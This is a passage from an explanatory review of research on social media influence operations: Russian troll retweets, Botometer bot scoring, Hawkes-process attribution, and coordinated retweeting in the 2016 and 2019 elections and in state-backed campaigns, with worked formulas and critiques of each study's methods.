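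The team then ran the users through Botometer, also called Bot or Not, which bases its bot scores on more than 1,000 features, including posting times, contacts and language. It labelled about 5% of the liberal users and 11% of the conservative ones as bots. An earlier study, *Analyzing the Digital Traces of Political Manipulation* (2018), had found 40,224 users who retweeted the trolls. Of these, 2,126 had bot scores above 0.5, the usual threshold.

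If 11% of the accounts that retweeted TEN_GOP were bots, and they retweeted as often as people did, people made about 5.3 million of its external retweets. If each bot retweeted three times as often as a person, bots made 27% of the retweets and people made about 4.4 million. These figures are only rough illustrations, because the 11% does not refer to TEN_GOP's retweeters in particular.

Botometer looks for signs of automation, so it may miss a fake persona that somebody runs by hand. It may also mistake a very active retiree for a bot. But for most of TEN_GOP's retweets to be fake, millions would have had to come from accounts that Twitter did not list and that Botometer rated as human. The supportive replies also suggest a real audience. Most of the retweets probably came from people, though the exact share is unknown.

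### What did the trolls set off?

Some people who shared the trolls' material would have shared it anyway, especially when it was a link to a news story. Zannettou and colleagues tried to estimate how much posting the trolls caused using a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which events make further events more likely, as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely.

Here, an event is somebody posting a particular link. The model assumes that the link turns up in each community at some background rate, and that every post then raises the rate for a while:

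Rate of new posts = background rate + Σ (remaining boost from each earlier post)

The boost fades with time, and its size depends on where the earlier post appeared and which community is responding. The researchers fit the model to the times of all the posts, then use it to estimate what caused each one.

Suppose ordinary Twitter users post a link once an hour on average. A troll posts it too, and ten minutes later the troll's post is raising that rate by 0.25 posts per hour. If an ordinary user posts the link at that moment, the chance that the troll caused it is 0.25 / 1.25, or 20%.

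The team followed 48,497 links that the Russian trolls had shared. It estimated that the trolls caused 1.29% of other Twitter users' posts of these links, 1.9% of the posts on Gab, a social network popular with the far right, and 1.08% of those on the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan. Other Twitter users also caused about 7% of the trolls' posts.

By the same estimate, every 100 posts by the trolls led to about ten posts by other Twitter users. The estimate of ten may be much too low, because the other users' tweets came from a 1% sample of Twitter, while the trolls' tweets seem to have come from the full archive. If so, each tweet by another user in the data represents about 100 tweets on Twitter.

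The estimates are sensitive to the data in other ways too. *Disinformation Warfare* (2018), by Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues, applied the method to only 27,000 tweets by about 1,000 trolls and put the trolls' share of link posts on Twitter at 0.01%, less than a hundredth of the later figure. The trolls' estimated influence on Twitter was about four times as high for articles from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, as for other news.

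The model relies on timing, so if the trolls post a breaking story quickly, it may attribute some of the later sharing to them even if everyone heard the news on television. It also covers only links, which leaves out the slogans, jokes and personal remarks that made some personas popular. The 1.29% is a share of posts containing links the trolls had shared, so it doesn't apply to Twitter as a whole. It also combines the effects of the trolls' own posts with those of their amplification, so it doesn't measure induced retweets.

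### Who saw the tweets

The retweets show that the personas found an audience, but are weak evidence of how large or varied it was. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the 2016 campaign and collected the tweets that could have appeared in those users' feeds. They counted a user as exposed to a tweet if it was in the user's feed, whether or not the user read it.

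About 15 people, 1% of the respondents, accounted for 70% of the exposures to the Russian accounts, and 10% of the respondents accounted for 98%. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many of those accounts' tweets in their feeds as Democrats or independents did.

Most of the respondents' exposure to the agency's tweets came through retweets by ordinary accounts they followed, rather than from following the personas directly. By election day, retweets accounted for 75–80% of this exposure.

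Eady and colleagues estimate that 32 million Americans had at least one of the tweets in their feeds in the eight months before the election. For most of them, these tweets were a tiny part of what they saw. In the last month of the campaign, respondents' feeds contained an average of four tweets a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The typical respondent's feed contained no tweets from the Russian accounts in a given week.

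The team then checked whether people with more exposure changed their minds more between April and November. Exposure had no meaningful relationship with their positions on eight policy issues, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or how they voted. On average, the model put the vote for Trump 0.18 percentage points lower than it would have been without the tweets. The 90% interval ran from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78, so the data fit a small effect in either direction or none.

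This is good evidence against a large effect on the people who saw most of the tweets. But exposure was not randomly assigned, so the study cannot establish cause and effect. Its estimates also depend heavily on a small group of committed Republicans, most of whom probably supported Trump already. The estimates are much weaker evidence of how, for example, Left Trolls affected the Black activists they courted. On 17 of the 18 policy and polarisation measures, the team could rule out relationships larger than 0.2 standard deviations, but not smaller ones.

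The study also covers only Twitter, while the agency worked on Facebook and Instagram as well. Changing votes may not have been the agency's main aim. Warren and Linvill argue that it wanted to deepen existing divisions and weaken Americans' trust in their institutions over many years. Eady and colleagues asked people how far apart they thought the candidates were, but followed those people for only one campaign. They warn that the operation may still have damaged faith in American elections.

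## Bots and unreliable news in the 2016 US election

Twitter's list of Internet Research Agency accounts let researchers separate that network's retweets from everyone else's. There is no such list for the many other automated accounts that posted about the 2016 election, so researchers have had to judge from an account's behaviour whether software ran it. *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2018) used this method to study how articles from unreliable websites spread on Twitter.

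The team collected 13.6 million public tweets that linked to 120 such sites between mid-May 2016 and the end of March 2017. News organisations and fact-checkers had listed these sites as regular publishers of hoaxes, misleading stories or satire. "Low-credibility" therefore describes the site and not each article, but the team could verify fewer than 15% of the articles in a random sample. For comparison, the team also collected 1.1 million tweets linking to seven fact-checking sites. It began tracking 49 of the 120 sites only in December 2016. According to the list Shao and colleagues published with their 2017 preprint, these included Breitbart, so its articles are missing from the data on the campaign.

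Most of the articles got little attention, but a few spread widely. Four days before the election, one site published a made-up story about Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman and an occult ritual, and more than 30,000 tweets linked to it. These accounts were sharing sensational stories written by others, whereas the Russian personas had mostly gotten retweets with opinions and jokes.

### How a bot score is made

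The team used Botometer, a classifier from its own laboratory. The developers trained it on tens of thousands of accounts already labelled as bots or humans. It scores a new account in four steps:

1. It collects up to 200 of the account's latest tweets and up to 100 recent tweets that mention it.
2. It turns these tweets and the public profile into measurements, such as the account's age and its ratio of retweets to original posts.
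3. A large set of decision trees compares the measurements with those of the labelled accounts and produces a raw result.
4. A formula converts the raw result into a score between 0 and 1.

The formula in the last step is a logistic curve:

Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × raw result + b))) 

The developers choose a and b so that the score works like a probability. For example, about 70% of the training accounts that score around 0.7 should be bots. This may not hold in a group where bots are much rarer than in the training data.

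At the usual Botometer threshold of 0.5, an account that scores 0.51 counts as a likely bot, and one that scores 0.49 as a likely human. In the developers' tests, Botometer achieved an area under the curve of 94%, which means that a randomly chosen labelled bot has a 94% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen labelled human. This figure is not the share of accounts that Botometer labels correctly.

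A likely bot doesn't necessarily belong to an influence operation, so this split differs from the one between internal and external retweets.

### A few very active accounts

Shao and colleagues scored a random sample of 915 accounts that had shared at least one of the articles, and labelled 54 of them (6%) as likely bots. Those 54 posted 31% of the sample's tweets linking to the sites, an average of 66 tweets each, compared with nine for each likely human. The team also scored 961 of the accounts that shared the articles most. A third of these were likely bots, so the classifier rated most of them as people.

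People also did most of the retweeting. Likely humans retweeted articles posted by likely bots almost as much as articles posted by other likely humans, and this held when the team moved the threshold between the two groups to 0.4 or 0.6. Shao and colleagues conclude that people, as a group, do not discriminate between bots and humans when they retweet. But the comparison uses total retweets, not retweets per post or per view. If bots posted more links than people did, similar totals would mean that a bot's post attracted fewer retweets on average than a person's.

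The team also describes two tactics, the first of which was to share stories early. In the first hour after each of the 1,000 most viral stories appeared, likely bots were most common in the first few seconds. The second was to mention users with large followings, perhaps to get those users to share the link. The accounts with the highest bot scores tended to do this. One account mentioned Donald Trump in 19 tweets that all linked to the same false claim about illegal votes.

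Bots may also be active early without anyone intending to make an article go viral, because a program that automatically tweets every new article from a site will be among the first to post each one.

### Did the bots cause the human shares?

The more often likely bots tweeted an article, the more often people did, and human sharing rose faster than in proportion. A power law can describe such a pattern:

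Human tweets = c × (bot tweets)^a

If the exponent a is 1, articles with twice as many bot tweets have twice as many human tweets. If a is 1.2, a value invented for illustration, they have about 2.3 times as many human tweets. Shao and colleagues found that human tweets increased more than proportionally with bot tweets for unreliable articles, but only proportionally for fact-checks. They interpret the difference as a sign that bots amplified the unreliable articles.

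But the pattern can arise even when bots have no influence. Suppose 20 automated accounts tweet every article from a certain site. A dull article gets those 20 tweets and another 50 from people. A sensational one gets 5,000 from people, and 20 more bots that look for popular stories also tweet it. The sensational article has twice as many bot tweets and a hundred times as many human tweets, but the bots caused none of the extra human tweets. The fact-checks do not rule this out, because likely bots posted only four of the 598 tweets that linked to them in the random sample.

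The team also removed accounts from the data to see how much of the spread depended on them. It built a network of 227,363 accounts that had retweeted one another's links to the sites before the election. It then deleted accounts one at a time, starting with those with the highest bot scores, and counted the articles and retweets that remained. It repeated this starting with the accounts that retweeted most, and again starting with the most retweeted accounts.

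Deleting the most retweeted accounts worked best, and few of these were likely bots. Deleting the accounts with the highest bot scores came second at reducing the number of different articles. It also removed many of the retweets once about 10% of the network, or 22,700 accounts, had been deleted. But if only 6% of the whole network scored above 0.5, as in the random sample, about 9,000 of those deleted accounts would be likely humans by the team's threshold.

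The test shows how many recorded retweets involved certain accounts. It assumes that people who retweeted a deleted account would not have found the same article elsewhere, which probably makes a ban look more effective than it would be. The way Twitter records retweets may have the opposite effect. Its data link every retweet to the original author, so deleting an account in the middle of a cascade removes that account's retweet but leaves those of the people who saw the post through it.

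Random assignment would give a firmer answer, as it did in the experiments with fake upvotes. Without it, the number of induced retweets in these data is unknown.

### How influential were the bots?

Bessi and Ferrara (2016), in *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion*, had already compared how people respond to bots and to one another, using 20.7 million tweets about the election from September and October 2016. People retweeted bots at about the same rate as they retweeted other people, but they replied to other people about ten times as much as to bots. Someone can retweet a post they like even if the account that posted it cannot hold a conversation.

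Many of the bots retweeted other people. Ten of the 13 example tweets in Bessi and Ferrara's paper were retweets, including one of a tweet by Trump. Twitter credits every retweet to the original author, so counting who retweets whom can miss the bots' role in spreading a tweet.

Bessi and Ferrara estimated that bots were about 15% of the users in the election discussion and wrote 19% of the tweets. However, they ran their bot classifier on only the 50,000 most active accounts, about 2% of the total, and extrapolated to the rest. Rizoiu, Graham and colleagues object in *#DebateNight* that this could inflate the estimate, because the classifier takes activity into account. They tried to score all 1.45 million users who tweeted about the first presidential debate while it was on. Only 17,561, or 1.2%, scored at least 0.6, the higher threshold they chose for counting an account as a bot.

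The same study found that the average bot was 2.5 times as influential as the average human, measured by how many further retweets each account's tweets were likely to have set off. The comparison counts only users who scored 0.2 or less as humans, and it leaves out the roughly 60% of users who scored between the two groups. A few successful accounts also raise the bots' average. The average bot had ten times as many followers as the average human, but the median bot had 190 and the median human 253. Some of the successful accounts may have been organisations run by teams of people, which the classifier often labels as bots.

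How influential bots appear also depends on which accounts researchers compare them with. In *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*, González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021) found that bots attracted more attention than ordinary human accounts but much less than verified ones, which then belonged mainly to public figures and organisations. Their data covered two events, including the 2018 Yellow Vest protests in France. According to The Daily Pennsylvanian (2021), bots far outnumbered verified media accounts, but the media accounts were much more likely to be retweeted. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *Twitter Bots May Not Be as Influential as You Think*, González-Bailón says the results cast doubt on bots' ability to dominate the flow of information. She leaves open whether bots have more effect when they hijack hashtags or game the ranking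 of posts.

Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral also emphasized the role of people in *The spread of true and false news online* (2018). They found that false stories spread more widely than true ones, and argued that bots alone could not explain the difference. Shao and colleagues reply that the study covered only stories that fact-checkers had examined and did not consider bots resharing links first posted by people. The two findings are compatible, because bots may help to spread many unreliable articles even if people's own preferences explain why false stories spread more widely than true ones.

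In later studies, the part bots play ranges from minor to substantial. *Characterizing YouTube and BitChute Content and Mobilizers During U.S. Election Fraud Discussions* (2022) labels only 2.8% of the accounts that shared videos in those discussions as bots. *Bots, disinformation, and the first impeachment of U.S. President Donald Trump* reports that a small number of bots produced a disproportionate share of the tweets about the impeachment and generally spread worse news sources than people did.

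Some other studies have found people less ready to retweet bots than Shao and colleagues did. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) cites a study of another political controversy in which 19% of interactions went from bots to people, and only 3% from people to bots. Geissler, Bär and colleagues (2022), in *Russian propaganda on social media during the 2022 invasion of Ukraine*, found a similar imbalance in 349,455 messages with hashtags such as #IStandWithRussia. Of the accounts they could score, they labelled 20% as bots. The bots made 26% of the retweets and mostly retweeted people, but people rarely retweeted them. The users whom bots mentioned also had fewer followers than those whom people mentioned, the reverse of the tactic Shao and colleagues describe.

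Geissler and colleagues think the bots' main role was to make real people's pro-Russian posts more prominent and to push the hashtags into Twitter's trending topics. The Internet Research Agency's personas also retweeted real users for much of 2016 and 2017. If bots made the hashtags trend, some people may have joined in without ever retweeting a bot, and a table of who retweets whom would not show the bots' influence on them.

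### When the bots are people

All these findings depend on the labels, and even a fairly accurate classifier can flag more people than bots when bots are rare. Twitter has put bots at about 5% of accounts, while some academic estimates go up to about 15%, according to *Design and analysis of tweet-based election models* (2023). Suppose a classifier catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 10% of people. Among 100,000 accounts, it would give these results:

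| | If 5% are bots | If 15% are bots |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bots flagged | 4,500 | 13,500 |
| People flagged | 9,500 | 8,500 |
| All flagged accounts | 14,000 | 22,000 |
| Bots as a share of flagged accounts | 32% | 61% |

In the first case, two-thirds of the accounts flagged as bots are human. A researcher who counted every flagged account as a bot would report that 14% of users were bots, nearly three times the true figure.

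The number of actual bots among the 54 likely bots in Shao and colleagues' sample depends heavily on how often the classifier mistakes people for bots. If it catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 1% of people, about 45 of the 54 are bots. If it instead wrongly flags 5% of people, about nine are. Nobody knows the true error rate for this group of users.

Mislabelling could also partly explain the finding that people retweet bots almost as much as they retweet other people. If many of the likely bots were really people, the two groups would attract similar responses. Mislabelling is a harder way to explain the difference in activity, unless the classifier tends to mistake very active people for bots.

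Geissler and colleagues checked Botometer against another program, Bot Sentinel, on 2,661 accounts. Botometer flagged 25.3% of them and Bot Sentinel 26.5%, which the team treats as evidence that Botometer measured the share of bots accurately. But the programs agreed on only 61.9% of individual accounts. Two programs that flagged those proportions at random would agree on:

(0.253 × 0.265) + (0.747 × 0.735) = 0.616, or 61.6%

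The observed agreement is therefore hardly better than chance. The team points out that Bot Sentinel looks for a wider range of bad behaviour, including trolling, so the two programs would not necessarily flag the same accounts. But in that case, their similar totals do little to confirm Botometer's figure.

The same study reports a burst of new bot accounts at the start of the invasion and cites it as evidence of a planned campaign. This may be right, but Botometer counts a recent creation date as one sign of a bot, so some of the new accounts may have belonged to people who joined Twitter to talk about the war.

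Botometer's developers had already answered some of these objections. Shao and colleagues, several of whom built the tool, report that their conclusions hold at different thresholds. In the preprint's appendix, they also compared bot scores with activity for 11,190 accounts and found almost no correlation (−0.007), so the classifier does not simply mistake busy people for bots. Ferrara, another developer, acknowledges with Bessi that early versions often flagged organisations as bots. They say a later version fixed this, and they found no recognisable organisations when they checked the few hundred highest-scoring accounts by hand.

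These checks help, but they can still mistake people for bots. Changing the bot-score threshold reclassifies borderline accounts, but a person who retweets slogans all day from a new account with a default profile may still score above it. Rizoiu and colleagues checked 100 users with scores above 0.5 by hand and found several humans among them. Raising the threshold to 0.6 reduced the errors by only 3%.

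Bot counts can also be too low. Shao and colleagues could not score 85 of the 1,000 accounts they first sampled, because the accounts had gone private or disappeared or Twitter had suspended them. Some of these accounts were probably bots. The bot-scoring tool's developers warn that algorithms make mistakes and that wrongly suspending even one legitimate user may raise concerns about censorship. They recommend using bot scores to choose accounts for people to review.

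### Activists after contact with bots

Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres (2024), in *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement*, followed Twitter users who discussed the climate movement Extinction Rebellion during protests in November and December 2019. To reduce false alarms, they counted an account as a bot only if both Botometer and at least one of their own classifiers flagged it. By this measure, 54% of the messages that people retweeted came from bots. Retweet counts do not show what happens to people after they engage with a bot.

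The study compared people who had replied to or quoted a bot with similar users who had not. It matched them on public figures such as their numbers of followers and posts, then compared how each group changed over the next 30 days:

Effect = change among people who engaged with a bot − change among matched users

Suppose the average tone of the first group's tweets falls from 0.10 to 0.02, on a scale from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), while the matched group's falls from 0.10 to 0.07. The estimated effect is −0.08 − (−0.03) = −0.05. Subtracting the matched group's change removes the influence of events that affected both groups equally, such as a badly received protest.

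People's tweets became more negative after they engaged with a bot, compared with those of matched users. They also tweeted more if it was an "astroturf" bot, which imitates grassroots political opinion, and less if it was another type. Their support for the protests hardly changed. About 7% of them switched sides, compared with 6% of the matched users.

The comparison is weaker than an experiment because people chose to reply to the bots. Someone who argues with a hostile account may already be getting angrier about the subject, and matching users by number of followers does not account for that. The matched users had probably seen bots' posts too, because so many were circulating. The study is therefore better evidence about people who answer bots than about people who only see or retweet them.

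In *Social bots weaken activist cohesion* (2026), the same three researchers looked at relationships between activists instead of their opinions. They mapped who retweeted or quoted whom among core participants in the Black Lives Matter discussion on 7–8 June 2020, shortly after the police killing of George Floyd, and again on 1–2 September. For each of 3,291 people, they calculated how many of the person's human contacts were also connected to one another:

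Clustering = connected pairs of contacts / possible pairs of contacts

Someone with four contacts has six possible pairs. If three of those pairs are connected, the person's clustering is 0.5.

Clustering fell more by September among people whose contacts had more links to bots in June. The same pattern appeared in close-knit groups and was strongest among the movement's supporters. Li and colleagues suggest that bots add noise that makes contact with other people less rewarding, which weakens the ties that help a movement reassemble.

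Their data would also fit a simpler explanation. The groups at the centre of the June protests probably attracted the most bots, and they may have had the most short-lived connections to lose once the protests died down. The researchers controlled for earlier connections and several account features, but they could not randomly assign contact with bots.

The study may also have mislabeled some people as bots. It classified 55% of the core participants as bots, or 42% at its strictest threshold. Li and colleagues say they avoided lower thresholds because mistaking people for bots would exaggerate the exposure they were trying to measure. If some of the accounts labeled as bots still belonged to people who retweeted constantly at the peak of the protests, then some of the measured exposure to bots was contact with the movement's most active members.

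## Coordinated retweeting in the 2019 UK election and in state campaigns

A bot score describes a single account, but researchers can also study what accounts do together, such as who retweets whom and which accounts keep retweeting the same posts. These patterns can show how a group amplifies other people's posts, but not whether its accounts are fake.

### The accounts that vanished after the Brexit vote

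In *The Brexit Botnet and User-Generated Hyperpartisan News*, Bastos and Mercea (2019) studied about 10 million tweets from the weeks around Britain's June 2016 referendum on EU membership. They later found that 13,493 of the accounts that posted these tweets had disappeared from Twitter. Of the missing accounts, 83% were less than about two years old, compared with 43% of the accounts that stayed active. 54% of the missing accounts had only retweeted others' posts about the referendum. They concluded that the missing accounts were a botnet, a network of automated accounts under common control.

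Bastos and Mercea then looked at who retweeted whom and found two groups with little overlap. One retweeted active users, so real people's posts received fake retweets, as they had from the Internet Research Agency's personas. The other retweeted accounts within the botnet. The botnet's posts quickly gained dozens or hundreds of retweets, but none reached 1,000, while nearly 100 posts by active users did. Bastos and Mercea found no evidence that the botnet substantially changed the campaign conversation.

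However, an account's disappearance is weak evidence that it was automated, because people delete their accounts and Twitter suspends humans as well as bots. Bastos and Mercea name @nero as a bot, but it belonged to Milo Yiannopoulos, a British commentator whom Twitter banned in July 2016. Some of the retweets they counted as bots retweeting other bots were therefore retweets of a real person.

### Comparing what accounts retweet

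For their study of the 2019 British election, Cinelli and colleagues did not need to decide which accounts were bots. They used a collection of 11,264,820 tweets by 1,179,659 users from the month before the vote. Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues (2020), in *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election*, had gathered it by following 13 election hashtags and the accounts of the two main parties and their leaders. The search for coordinated accounts had four steps:

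1. Select the 1% of users who retweeted most. These 10,782 people or bots made 44% of all the retweets.
2. List the tweets that each of them retweeted, and give popular tweets less weight.
3. Calculate how similar each pair of lists is, from 0 to 1.
4. Keep the 1% of pairs with the highest similarity, and count the accounts in them as coordinated.

The weights matter because thousands of strangers may retweet the same speech by a party leader, while two accounts that keep retweeting the same obscure posts are more likely to have something to do with each other. A common formula for the weight is:

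Weight of a tweet = ln(number of accounts / number of accounts that retweeted it)

The similarity of two lists is then:

Similarity = Σ (squared weights of shared tweets) / (length of list A × length of list B)

The "length" of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared weights.

Suppose there are 10,000 accounts. Half of them retweet a party leader's tweet, so it gets a weight of 0.69. Only ten accounts retweet each of several obscure tweets, so each of those gets a weight of 6.91. Ann and Bob both retweet the leader's tweet and the same obscure one, and each also retweets an obscure tweet that the other does not, so their similarity is 0.50. Carl retweets the leader's tweet and two obscure ones that Ann does not, so his similarity to Ann is 0.005. If all tweets had the same weight, Ann's similarity would be 0.67 to Bob and 0.33 to Carl, which would make Carl look much more like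 Ann than he should.

An earlier version of the method, in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020), kept only the most similar 0.5% of account pairs and excluded accounts with fewer than ten retweets. A stricter cut-off produces fewer false positives but misses more coordinated accounts. Any percentage cut-off will also flag accounts as coordinated in a group of unconnected people, because some pairs are always the most similar.

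### Pension campaigners and party supporters

Nizzoli and colleagues measured coordination on a scale instead of using a single cut-off. They removed the weakest links between accounts, then gradually stronger ones, and tracked which communities stayed connected. A group with a coordination of 0.9 is still largely intact when only the strongest 10% of links remain. *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (2021) also gives each account in the same data a score instead of a yes-or-no label.

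Nizzoli and colleagues found seven communities. Of the four large ones, three supported the Conservatives, Labour and the Scottish National Party respectively, and the fourth promoted tactical voting against the Conservatives. The three small ones were more tightly coordinated. One attacked Labour over antisemitism. Another campaigned for women born in the 1950s who had lost out when the state pension age rose. The third, with a coordination score of about 0.9, opposed the "loan charge", a tax on people who had used a particular tax-avoidance scheme.

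Cinelli and colleagues identified 1,192 coordinated accounts among the retweeters they studied. Coordination was largely unrelated to bot scores and to whether Twitter had suspended the account, and the data contain no evidence that most of the people behind these accounts were pretending to be somebody else. Many of the accounts may have belonged to real campaigners, since campaigners with a grievance have good reasons to retweet the same little-known posts. Their retweets would then be organic, even if they had organised them carefully.

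### Rebuilding the cascades

Cinelli and colleagues next selected 49,331 tweets that at least one coordinated account had retweeted but no coordinated account had written. Their results therefore concern the amplification of other people's posts and exclude any success these accounts had with their own.

To guess the path each tweet took, the team linked each retweeter to the account they followed that had most recently posted or retweeted it. For example, Priya posts a tweet at noon, Tom retweets it at 12:10 and Sara at 12:20. Lee, who follows all three, retweets it at 12:30. The team would link him to Sara, though he may have read Priya's original at 12:05. If Lee followed none of them, the team would leave him unconnected, assuming he found the tweet through a search or Twitter's list of trends.

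DeVerna and colleagues, whose rebuilt trees shared few links, also compared the trees' depth, width and how much they spread through long chains rather than a single broadcast. Across ten sets of rules, one of which relied on follower links, the results differed significantly in 122 of 135 comparisons. Rules that gave more weight to recent retweets produced longer chains. The rule that linked Lee to Sara always chooses the account he follows that shared the post most recently, so it may credit retweeters with readers who came straight from the author.

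### Closer to the author, and faster

With the trees in place, Cinelli and colleagues compared the 1,192 coordinated accounts with the other retweeters.

| Average per account | Coordinated | Others |
|---|---:|---:|
| Steps from the author | 1.26 | 1.56 |
| Minutes between the tweet and the retweet | 259 | 354 |
| Retweeters directly below the account | 0.61 | 0.53 |

The coordinated accounts retweeted about an hour and a half sooner and were closer to the author. These findings partly overlap, because few people can come between the author and someone who retweets early.

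Both differences may also reflect how active the accounts were. People who use Twitter all day tend to see and retweet things sooner than people who check it occasionally, with or without coordination. At least 94% of the accounts in the "others" column must come from outside the top 1% of retweeters, because that top 1% has 10,782 members and the cascades contain 205,277 retweeters. This contradicts the statement by Cinelli and colleagues that all the accounts they studied were in the top 1%, which would have made the two groups equally active.

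The difference in the last row is small and may be due to chance. Cinelli and colleagues calculated these averages from 50,000 random samples of each group. The average for the coordinated accounts typically varied by about 0.12 from sample to sample, more than the 0.08 gap between the groups. The researchers report the gap as statistically significant, but their test compares the two sets of sample averages. With so many samples, even a difference well within the margin of error for the accounts themselves can test as significant. Most of the gap also comes from a few unusually successful accounts.

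The team then calculated how much of each cascade would be cut off without the coordinated accounts. The share ranged from almost none to almost all, so removing these accounts did not reliably break up the cascades. In one cascade of 911 accounts, 108 coordinated ones stood between the author and 82% of the ordinary retweeters. In another, 16 of the 20 accounts were coordinated, but no ordinary user had retweeted through them.

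Coordinated accounts made up a larger share of small cascades than of big ones. Cinelli and colleagues suggest that these accounts help a post at the start, after which ordinary users spread it further. But the same pattern could appear even if the accounts had no effect on a cascade's growth. If 20 friends retweet everything their campaign posts, they will make up half of a cascade of 40 and 0.5% of a cascade of 4,000.

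### The ceiling at 50%

Cinelli and colleagues also found what they call a saturation point. They counted the links in each tree that joined a coordinated account to an ordinary one, and compared their share with the share of coordinated accounts in the cascade. This curve fitted the results:

Share of mixed links = 0.578 × (1 − e^(−3.1 × share of coordinated accounts))

When 10% of the accounts are coordinated, the curve shows 15% mixed links. That share rises to 31% when a quarter of the accounts are coordinated, 46% at half, and only 52% at three quarters. The team concludes that a small number of coordinated accounts can efficiently involve ordinary users, and that adding more is useless once they make up about half of the cascade.

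Mixed links do not establish this conclusion, because they run in both directions. A link counts as mixed when an ordinary user retweets through a coordinated account or when a coordinated account retweets an ordinary user. All the authors in this data were ordinary users. If ten coordinated accounts retweet an author and nobody else does, all ten links are mixed, even though the accounts have not involved anyone else. The coordinated accounts were on average only 1.26 steps from the author, so a large share of the mixed links probably come from coordinated accounts retweeting authors directly.

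A figure near 50% is also unsurprising. If half the accounts in a cascade are coordinated and accounts link at random, the chance that a link joins a coordinated account to an uncoordinated one is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 50%. The curve also doesn't come from an experiment in which coordinated accounts were added to a cascade. It compares different tweets, which may have attracted different audiences for many other reasons.

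### A score out of the best possible

Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, propose a measure that counts only links in the useful direction. A coordinated account scores one point for every ordinary account directly below it in the tree. The total is then divided by the highest total that the same number of accounts could have reached from any positions in that tree:

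Influence = points scored / best possible points

Take a small tree in which the author has two retweeters, a and b. Three people retweet through a, and one retweets through b. If one of these accounts is coordinated, its influence depends on which one it is:

| Coordinated account | Ordinary accounts directly below | Influence |
|---|---:|---:|
| The author | 2 | 67% |
| a | 3 | 100% |
| b | 1 | 33% |
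| Anyone below a or b | 0 | 0% |

If b is the coordinated account, it scores 1 out of a possible 3. Coordinated accounts score nothing for reaching one another, so if b and the account below it are both coordinated, they score 0 out of a possible 4. Accounts a and b together would have scored the full 4.

The team's program works up the tree from the bottom, because trying every arrangement would take far too long in a large cascade. For each account, it finds the best score for the part of the tree below, once assuming the account is coordinated and once assuming it is not. It then combines these results at the next level up, until it reaches the author.

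Di Marco and colleagues applied the measure to 4,116 of the British cascades, excluding those with fewer than 15 accounts and a few very large ones. Coordinated accounts did well in some small cascades, but in larger ones with more coordinated accounts, they typically achieved about 10% of the maximum possible influence.

That result seems poor partly because the best arrangement, against which it is measured, may put a coordinated account in the author's position, while Cinelli and colleagues had removed every tweet with a coordinated author. Suppose 90 accounts retweet a post directly from its author, and ten more retweet it through one of those 90, a coordinated account. The coordinated account scores 10 and the author's position is worth 90, so the account's influence is 11%, even though no other retweeter did better. A fairer comparison would leave the author out of the search for the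 best arrangement.

### State campaigns and the independent cascade model

Di Marco and colleagues also studied state-backed campaigns that Twitter had exposed. Twitter identified these accounts through its own investigations, so there is much better reason to think they were fake. The data also include other users who posted about the same topics with the same hashtags. For each campaign, the team built a network linking each account to those that retweeted it, and kept only the statistically significant links.

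These networks combine retweets of many different posts, so there is no single tree to score. The team instead simulated how a message might spread, using the independent cascade model:

1. The campaign's accounts start out active, meaning that they have shared the message.
2. Each active account gets one chance to activate each account it has a link to. The team's main results use a 30% chance of success.
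3. Each newly activated account gets one chance with each of its own links.
4. The simulation stops when a round activates nobody new. The influence is the average number of active accounts at the end of repeated runs.

In the small tree above, starting from account a gives an average of 1 + (3 × 0.3) = 1.9 active accounts. Starting from the author gives 1 + (2 × 0.3) + (4 × 0.3 × 0.3) = 1.96. The author's average is now slightly higher than a's because this model also counts people further down the tree.

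The team compared each campaign's accounts with two groups of the same size, one chosen at random and one taken from the network's most densely connected core. Core accounts are usually good at spreading content, but they are not always the best possible choice, so a campaign's accounts can outperform them.

Most of the Iranian campaigns scored highly, as did those from Ecuador and Cuba. The Russian, Chinese and Thai campaigns generally did worse against the core accounts, and the random accounts usually came last. The order stayed largely the same when the chance of success was set anywhere from 10% to 90%. Campaigns with more accounts did not score clearly better relative to the core (correlation 0.14), which suggests that the accounts' positions in the network mattered more than their number.

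The networks used to compare countries contained very different shares of campaign accounts. One Russian network had seven among 10,141 accounts, and another had 1,354 among 5,579. In the United Arab Emirates network, 37% of the accounts belonged to the campaign and were therefore already active before the simulation began. These figures describe particular sets of accounts that Twitter caught, so they are a poor guide to which governments run the most effective campaigns.

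Di Marco and colleagues tested whether the British accounts had done worse only because the method was different. They extracted a tree from each state network and scored it relative to the best possible score. Most trees scored highly. The team concludes that the two methods agree, and that the British accounts either had little influence or were the wrong accounts to look at.

The state campaigns may also look more effective because their accounts could gain links by writing posts that others retweeted, while the accounts in the British cascades could only pass on other people's posts. This difference would favour the state campaigns even if both groups were equally skilled. A further limitation is that the extracted trees can join a retweet of one post to a retweet of another, so a single message may never have travelled the whole path.

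Di Marco and colleagues say their simulations estimate "structural diffusion potential", or how far a post could spread from those positions. The model gives every link the same chance of passing the post on and doesn't account for the post's content, its ranking in the feed or the reader's interest. Neither the model nor the British trees can show how many retweets a campaign caused.

### When almost every post is a retweet

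Accounts that retweet the same things and write almost nothing themselves may be run by people rather than software. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (Elmas, Silva and colleagues, 2026) helps check this with 4.57 million tweets by 1.52 million users, nearly all from the first ten weeks of the war in 2023. The study looked for accounts that shared the same hashtags, links, wording or images, or retweeted the same people, and kept only the most similar 0.001% of account pairs. This left 541 accounts in 11 groups.

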